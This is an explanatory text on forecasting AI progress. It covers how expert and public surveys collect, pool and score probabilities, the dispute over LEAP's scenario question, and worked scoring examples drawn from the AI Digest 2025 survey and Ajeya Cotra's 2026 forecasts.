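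Even in a long record of forecasts, measured accuracy can depend on which events happened to occur. Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) examined expert judgments from 1988 and 1997 about risks up to 25 years ahead. They calculated that the experts' lead over generalists would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

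Sometimes a forecast leads people to act. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January, counting unreported ones, if nobody did more to stop the disease. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The estimate added to the pressure on governments to send help, but new cases in Liberia began falling around the time it came out, before most of the foreign treatment centres had opened, so the forecast probably contributed only a little to the decline.

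In experiments, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that showing people a candidate's probability of winning made them more certain of the result and less willing to vote. A forecast can also help make itself true. Chip companies used Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, as a schedule for their research.

In principle, a forecaster can allow for a predictable reaction. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points in the published forecast reduce that chance by 2 points. Someone who publishes 40% will be wrong, because the warning lowers the chance to 32%. The forecast that remains correct after publication satisfies

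x = 40 − 0.2x

which gives x = 33.3%. In practice nobody knows the 0.2 for a scenario about AI. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, so it reached at least one person with the power to change what happens. But there is no good evidence that it changed a policy, and its effect could go either way. A story about a race with China could persuade officials to slow down, or to race harder.

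This uncertainty lets forecasters excuse a predicted disaster that doesn't happen by claiming that the warning worked. Tetlock's experts similarly said they had made "the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry. Collins reports that Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for this, and the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. A forecaster who expects a warning to change events should name in advance who would have to act and what they would do, so that a grader can check whether they did it.

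## Collecting and pooling probabilities

A forecaster who has assigned probabilities to a scenario can check them against those of other people, who know different things and make different mistakes. But surveys of similar experts can produce forecasts decades apart for similar events. The gap may reflect real disagreement, or differences in whom the researchers asked, how they worded the question or how they combined the answers.

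### Who answers, and for what reward

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It also held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, about threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Metaculus takes forecasts from the public all year round.

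| | Who answers | What earns a reward | Usual way of combining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Authors of papers at leading AI conferences | Taking part, whatever the answer | Fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves |
| LEAP | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | Each completed survey, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations | Median of each group |
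| XPT | 169 experts and superforecasters | Accuracy, predicting other people's forecasts, and good explanations | Median of each group |
| Metaculus | Anyone with an account | A public score, and money in some tournaments | Median that gives recent forecasts more weight |

A large survey reaches many researchers cheaply, but respondents face no penalty for careless answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. It also notes that the AI Impacts estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 just a year later. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may have changed researchers' minds, but the shift may also reflect who chose to answer each time.

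Because LEAP surveys the same people again, its results can distinguish between these explanations. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that people who answered both times did change their opinions slightly, with the average rising by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

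For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters receive $1,000, although the median superforecaster spent longer on each survey (90 minutes, compared with 44 for the median expert). Members of the public receive $8 per survey.

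Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the Institute's lists took part. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to people from overrepresented groups and found that the main results hardly changed. However, weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers measured, which did not include, for example, an interest in forecasting.

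The XPT had a harder problem with rewards because it could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of other superforecasters and experts, and the people who predicted the others best scored highest. If a careful group tends to get close to the truth, participants can predict its answer well by working out the truth themselves. But if the group shares a bias, the method rewards participants for anticipating that bias.

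Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight because people often make a forecast and never return to it. Its pooled forecast can therefore change within hours of news, while survey results can't change until the next round. The drawback is that Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, so a question about AI catastrophe will attract people who already think about the subject, and the group can change from month to month.

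### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked some researchers when AI would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when it would be able to do every *occupation*. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that they differed by more than 69 years, with the later one in the next century. A forecaster can therefore cite either date from the survey as "when AI researchers expect machines to do all human work".

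Forecasts also depend on whether a question fixes the probability or the date. A fixed-probability question asks when the chance of an event will reach a given level, such as 50%. A fixed-year question asks for the chance by a given date, such as 40 years from now. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who got the fixed-probability question gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of human-level AI, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Fixed-year questions generally led to later forecasts. AI Impacts gives each version to some of its respondents and combines the results, which averages out the effect but doesn't show which version is closer to what people believe.

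The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect than these when it surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the XPT. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

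People who think something is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes naturally. The lightning example may also have lowered the answers by suggesting that the researchers expected tiny numbers. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It is also weak evidence about experts, most of whom had a view before anyone asked. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the public's 5% as a belief about extinction at all.

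Small differences in what a question covers can matter for events like human extinction, so surveys sometimes test several versions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which each participant received one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause it, the second that humans' inability to control AI would cause it, and the third that AI advances would cause it within 100 years. The last two are special cases of the first, so consistent respondents would give them lower or equal probabilities.

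The safest approach is to ask for each probability in two formats and check whether the answers agree. If someone says "2%" and then "1 in 10,000", the next step is to show them both answers and let them choose.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, they predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

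titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with noticing that the 23%, which the Institute at first reported as a probability, was a predicted share of votes.

An example adapted from titotal's shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, 90% of the panel will recognise it and choose "rapid". If it isn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is

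0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The best answer also depends on how the Institute scores it. According to titotal, the score uses the squared difference between the predicted share and the actual one. An answer of x then has an expected penalty of

0.23 × (0.9 − x)² + 0.77 × (0.2 − x)²

which is smallest when x is the mean, 36%. If the score used the plain difference instead, the best answer would be the median outcome, 20%. One belief, a 23% chance of rapid progress, therefore leads to an answer of 36% or 20% depending on a scoring rule that many panelists probably didn't think about.

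The published 23% can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how accurately panelists expect each other to judge it. If a panelist who answers 23% expects, as above, that 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and 20% would see it where it hadn't happened, that panelist thinks rapid progress has only a 4% chance. If they expect the whole panel to judge correctly, they think the chance is 23%. If they expect only 60% to recognise rapid progress and 5% to see it where it hadn't happened, they think the chance is 33%.

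The Institute asked about votes because they can be counted, whereas a direct question about how fast progress was could be impossible to score if people still disagree in 2030. Ezra Karger, who helps lead the project, also argued that the question is useful when a panelist is stubborn, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still honestly predict what their colleagues will say. titotal replied that one number can't separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance, or from someone who thinks the panel votes at random.

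Some panelists probably answered the simpler question anyway. The scenarios ran to three and a half pages with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then adding a question about the panel that can be scored. This would have taken panelists a little longer, but it would have made the result usable. The 23% is a rough sign that most experts don't expect rapid progress, and it shouldn't go into a calculation as a probability.

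Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. In the slow scenario, robots in some homes can already make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, while Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Panelists had to choose the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covers futures with far less progress than it describes. But calling this much progress slow may have led panelists to expect more progress. The Institute could test this by giving half the panel a scenario in which AI barely improves.

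### Five forecasts, four answers

Once the probabilities are in, someone has to combine them. Let the forecasts be p₁ to pₙ, and convert each to odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). The common methods are:

- **Median:** the middle forecast when they are in order.
- **Mean:** (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), which converts back to the probability O ÷ (1 + O).
- **Extremizing:** raise the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1, giving Oᵃ ÷ (1 + Oᵃ). This moves the result away from 50%.

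Suppose five people estimate the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 as 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%. The first row of the table pools these numbers with *a* = 1.5. Each of the other rows changes one forecast.

| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 70% | 10% | 23.2% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Lowest becomes one in a million | 10% | 23.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
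| Highest becomes 99% | 10% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 14.2% |

When a sceptic's forecast falls from 1% to one in a million, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 12.5% to 2.2% because the sceptic's odds have shrunk by a factor of about 10,000. That drop is right if the sceptic has a good reason for such confidence, but the lightning experiment suggests that many tiny numbers result from the format of the question. A forecast of exactly 0% is worse still, because it makes the pooled forecast zero regardless of the other answers. The median stays the same in both cases, which limits the influence of careless answers but also of one person who knows something important.

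Extremizing makes sense when each forecaster has different evidence. Suppose five forecasters start at 50% and each sees a separate clue that raises the estimate to 70%. Someone who saw all five independent clues would multiply the odds and get (7 ÷ 3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. Any average of the five forecasts, however, is 70%. If all five saw the same clue, 70% is correct and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. Forecasters of AI progress read many of the same papers and look at the same METR chart, so there is less reason to extremize their forecasts than those of people with separate sources.

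The direction can also be wrong. The formula pushes away from 50%, so it turned 12.5% into 5.1%. If the forecasters had all started from a base rate of 5%, however, their evidence on balance *raised* the probability, and pooling it should raise the probability further. Measuring the odds relative to the base rate fixes this:

pooled odds = base odds × (O ÷ base odds)ᵃ

With a base rate of 5% and the same a of 1.5, the result is 19%. Changing the base rate nearly quadrupled the result, so anyone who extremizes should also publish the unextremized figure.

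Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median performs quite well in many settings, which makes it a sensible default. It doesn't work when the probabilities have to add up to 100%. If three people give slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70, the medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. The means are 33%, 37% and 30%, which add up to 100%. LEAP uses the mean for its scenario questions for this reason.

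The mean and median of forecast dates can differ by decades. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a much older survey, whose possible answers started at 2012. The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, and the mean was 2081. People could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers can raise a mean substantially. They could also answer "never", which can't be included in a mean.

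A median of medians says nothing about how unsure anyone is. The median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. Half the experts gave central forecasts between 9% and 30%, but each of them was also unsure. Combining both gives a range of 7.3% to 34.6% for the middle half of the outcomes. The rule for combining them is

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters' means

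If one person expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, their pooled distribution has a variance of 125, with 25 from their individual uncertainty and 100 from their disagreement. Its standard deviation is about 11 points, so someone who looked only at the individual forecasts would underestimate the uncertainty by more than half. Across LEAP's questions, individual uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the total variance. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the distributions of several well-calibrated people gives a result that is no longer calibrated.

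### The record so far

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
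| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, so the true figure is much lower.

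Superforecasters and experts both expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

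Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend extrapolation. A panel's forecasts of AI progress are therefore best reported alongside a simple extrapolation.

LEAP is newer and many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040, so there is less evidence of its accuracy. One forecast already looks too low. In 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and only 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The question covered the three easier tiers. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Epoch AI's corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier. Unless models do much worse on the easier problems, AI passed the median forecast for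 2030 about four years early.

The panel may also have been too cautious about METR's time horizons. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median would then be right only if the record rose by just 10% in the remaining seven months.

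Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling every 216 days, almost exactly METR's long-run trend of 212 days. The typical expert's forecast therefore didn't reflect the faster pace since 2023. At that pace, doubling every 131 days, the forecast would have been 5.8 hours. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a forecaster using their number should know which trend it implies.

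### From near-term accuracy to long-range questions

The XPT participants who did best on the 38 questions don't agree about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100, so their record so far is almost no help in choosing between those estimates.

Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the two groups to converge once each had heard what the other knew. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion moved neither group much, even though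 participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants mainly looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they didn't expect to face embarrassment if their forecasts for 2100 proved wrong.

Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict others' forecasts. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes this as a reason to favour the lower numbers, because people who can predict their opponents' answers plausibly understand their arguments best.

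That is possible, but the evidence is thin. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and often discuss forecasts with each other. The top fifth of the AI experts was five people. The score may also partly measure how typical someone's own forecasts are. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so if most participants give low numbers, those who also give low numbers will guess the others' forecasts well without understanding anybody's argument.

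The near-term misses are a reason to expect capabilities sooner than these panels forecast, but they don't show how much sooner. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year for it is 2050. Because that date is conditional, someone who held both views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, and would reach 50% around 2057. A forecaster who thinks the panel is too slow could reasonably move those dates earlier, but extinction also depends on whether people can control such systems, and scores on mathematics problems are poor evidence about that.

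The XPT's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but the more likely "no" would be almost no evidence about which group to trust, since it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

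## Scoring the forecasts

A grader needs a formula that turns the probability and the outcome into a penalty, because a 30% forecast isn't simply right or wrong when the event happens. The choice matters because some formulas give people a reason to state probabilities they don't believe.

### Yes-or-no questions

The most common formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

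Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The grader averages the scores over all the questions. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Squaring the difference makes honesty the best strategy. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q but states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

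which is smallest when p equals q. Suppose the penalty were the plain difference between p and o. Someone who believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so forecasters would do best to claim certainty about everything. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper and the plain difference isn't.

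The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln(P), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, although the first thought it ten times as likely. The logarithmic score separates them clearly, which makes it more useful for questions about catastrophes. But a single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes a forecaster's average logarithmic score infinitely bad. Graders can avoid this by treating any forecast below, say, 0.1% as 0.1%.

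### Quantities

Forecasters usually answer a question about revenue or a test score with a median and a few other percentiles. The pinball loss scores each percentile separately. If x is the stated value, y is the outcome and τ is the percentile written as a fraction, the loss is

τ × (y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − τ) × (x − y) if y is below x

The penalty for a median forecast is half its distance from the outcome. For a 75th percentile, the penalty per unit of error is three times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high, so forecasters do best to name a number they think the outcome has a 25% chance of exceeding.

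For example, the nine forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had a median forecast in March 2025 of $17.5 billion for annualized revenue at the end of the year. Their quartiles were $11.1 billion and $28.3 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The losses are 4.8 for the lower quartile, 6.5 for the median and 1.6 for the upper quartile, an average of 4.3.

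By August, the Metaculus estimate was $29.9 billion, and the loss on the median had fallen to 0.25. The August forecasters had five more months of revenue news, so they weren't necessarily more skilled. Graders should therefore compare forecasts made at about the same time.

To score a range, a grader can use the interval score:

(u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside

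Here l and u are the ends of the range and α is the probability that the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds ten to the score. The first term, the width of the range, discourages people from giving ranges so wide that they can't miss.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole distribution at once:

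CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is x or less. H(x) is 0 for values of x below the outcome and 1 for values at or above it. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will the result be x or less?" over every possible x. If a forecaster names one number with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

When a question has a few bins instead of a continuous range, the same idea becomes a short sum. On the 2025 Gallup question about computers and technology, early odds on Manifold gave an 11% chance of 0.2% or less, 31% of 0.5% or less, 49% of 1% or less, and 66%, 82% and 92% for the limits at 2%, 5% and 10%. The outcome was 0.625%, so the first two statements were false and the rest were true. The score is

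0.11² + 0.31² + 0.51² + 0.34² + 0.18² + 0.08² = 0.52

Spreading the probability equally over the seven bins would have scored 0.71. A forecaster who expected little change and put 60% on the bin from 0.2% to 0.5%, 30% on the next and 10% on the one after would have scored 0.37.

### Skill against a baseline

A score means little without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

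A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, or 100%. Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. The baseline could be always saying 50%, always giving the base rate, predicting no change or extending the trend. Forecasters look better against an easy baseline, so the grader should choose the baseline before seeing the outcomes. For a quantity that has risen every year, predicting no change is an easy baseline, and extending the trend is harder to beat and fairer.

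### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

Two people can get the same Brier score for different reasons. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to separate them. The grader groups together all the forecasts with the same stated probability, and then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

where

- calibration error = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × (pₖ − oₖ)²
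- discrimination = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × (oₖ − ō)²
- base-rate uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

Group k has nₖ of the N forecasts, its stated probability is pₖ, and a share oₖ of its events happened. The share of all events that happened is ō. Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
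| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Forty of the 100 events happened, so base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.240. Subtracting discrimination of 0.051 and adding calibration error of 0.013 gives a Brier score of 0.202. Someone who forecast 40% for every event would score 0.240, because their discrimination and calibration error would both be zero. This forecaster's skill against that baseline is 16%.

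Replacing each stated probability with the true share for its group would remove the calibration error but improve the score only to 0.189. To do much better, this forecaster would need to learn more about which events will happen.

Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions. If 1% of the events happen, a person who forecasts 1% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks very good but requires no insight. Brier scores on different sets of questions therefore can't be compared directly.

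A reliability diagram plots the calibration part, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that events happened more often than the forecaster said, and points below it mean they happened less often. In the invented record, the two points on the left are above the diagonal and the two on the right are below it. This flattened shape indicates overconfidence, because the forecaster's probabilities were too close to 0% and 100%. An underconfident forecaster's points would rise more steeply than the diagonal.

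Printing the number of forecasts beside each point helps readers judge whether a deviation could be luck. If the 90% forecasts were perfectly calibrated, 14 or fewer out of 20 would come true only about one time in ninety, so that point is good evidence of overconfidence. With perfectly calibrated 10% forecasts, six or more out of 40 would come true about one time in five, so that point could easily be luck.

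### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Most had found the survey through the group's newsletter or X, and every question was optional. Epoch AI reports that about 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Respondents' timelines were short. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

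The last column of the table shows the median forecast's skill relative to a forecast of no change from the value in the second column. Each forecast is scored by its distance from the outcome.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 73% |
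| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level reaches Medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes | |
| OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level reaches High | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | |
| OpenAI's persuasion level reaches High | Medium | 40% chance | Void | |
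| OpenAI's model autonomy level reaches Medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes | |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −461% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is a human expert's solution.

The benchmark forecasts were generally close, although Cybench and OSWorld improved faster than the median respondent expected. The revenue forecasts were far too low, partly because the printed starting value was out of date. The salience forecasts were too high, perhaps because people who follow AI closely overestimate how much others think about it.

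The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost perfect, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had a reported score of 24% on the benchmark, compared with 2% for earlier models. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was below 24%, so AI had passed it by the end of 2024, a year early. The median of the later forecasts was too high, and pooling the two groups nearly cancelled out the errors.

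The date of a forecast also affects its leaderboard ranking. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before o3, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Lifland kept his forecasts anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

Respondents' forecasts were further off on Cybench than on any other benchmark. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents had left and found that many respondents expected AI companies not to publish high scores, since evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny. The starting value was also too low, because AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

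On the five benchmarks, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. People can therefore agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, and a respondent's accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence that they are right about the date.

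About a third of respondents also gave 80% ranges.

| Question | Ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Salience | 111 | 73.0% |

Together, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, which looks like excellent calibration. But there were only seven outcomes, and everyone who answered a question was scored on the same one. If Anthropic had grown at an ordinary rate, perhaps 80% of the revenue ranges would have been right, without anyone forecasting differently. (The OSWorld share probably uses an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later raised to 72.6%.)

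### Why three risk questions prove nothing

Three of the risk questions resolved, all as "yes". The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, so their average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

This is slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The logarithmic score gives the same verdict, at 0.72 compared with 0.69.

Most of the penalty comes from the 30% forecast on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to help an expert invent a new threat. But OpenAI's definition of "High" also covered helping someone with only basic training to create a weapon, a possibility that respondents underestimated. How well the forecasters did overall depends on this one disputed resolution. AI Digest at first expected to void the question, and if it had, the average score would have been 0.14, far better than always saying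 50%.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have got this result. If the questions were independent, the chance of three yeses would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65, or about 12%, and the expected Brier score would be 0.23. Murphy's split can't separate poor calibration from chance here either. Because all three events happened, base-rate uncertainty and discrimination are both zero, which leaves the whole 0.26 as calibration error.

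The questions weren't independent, because one company assessed all three risks, often in the same models, and a more capable model tends to raise several levels at once. If the outcomes were as closely linked as these probabilities allow, the chance of a yes on all three would be 30%.

If a forecaster says 60% each time but the events happen 70% of the time, a grader needs about 180 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the usual 5% significance test. If the events happen 80% of the time, about 42 questions are enough. The AI Digest survey had four yes-or-no questions, so at four a year it would take 45 years to collect 180, even if respondents gave every one of them 60%.

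Linked questions make this worse. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, three questions are worth 1.9 and a hundred are worth 3.3. Writing more questions about the same year and the same few companies therefore adds very little. It works better to ask about many subjects and to repeat the survey over many years.

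The State of AI Report has a longer record, with 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a full-hit rate of 48%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points if the predictions were independent. Because the predictions don't come with probabilities, their calibration can't be judged from this rate. A team that gave each prediction about an even chance would be well calibrated at 48%, while one that was nearly sure of them would be overconfident.

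### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and "completely bombed" the revenue question, with a forecast of about $17 billion. She could place third despite this very large miss because most other people missed revenue too.

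On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year, most with a 20th and an 80th percentile. The two percentiles bound a 60% range, so α is 0.4 and each unit outside the range adds a penalty of five to the interval score. The last column gives the score if the latest value were the final one.

| Measure | Median | 60% range | Latest value | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
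| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 | At least 16 (May) | 25 if the horizon is 40 hours or less |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | None given | 167 (September) | None (2 points from the median) |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | About $118 billion without xAI | 240 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 1–7% | 1% (September) | 6 |
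| Net favorability of AI | +4 points | −10 to +8 | Needs a comparable poll | 18 if inside the range |

None of these forecasts is settled, because they concern 31 December and some of the data for that date will appear only in 2027. The scores have different units, so adding them would be meaningless.

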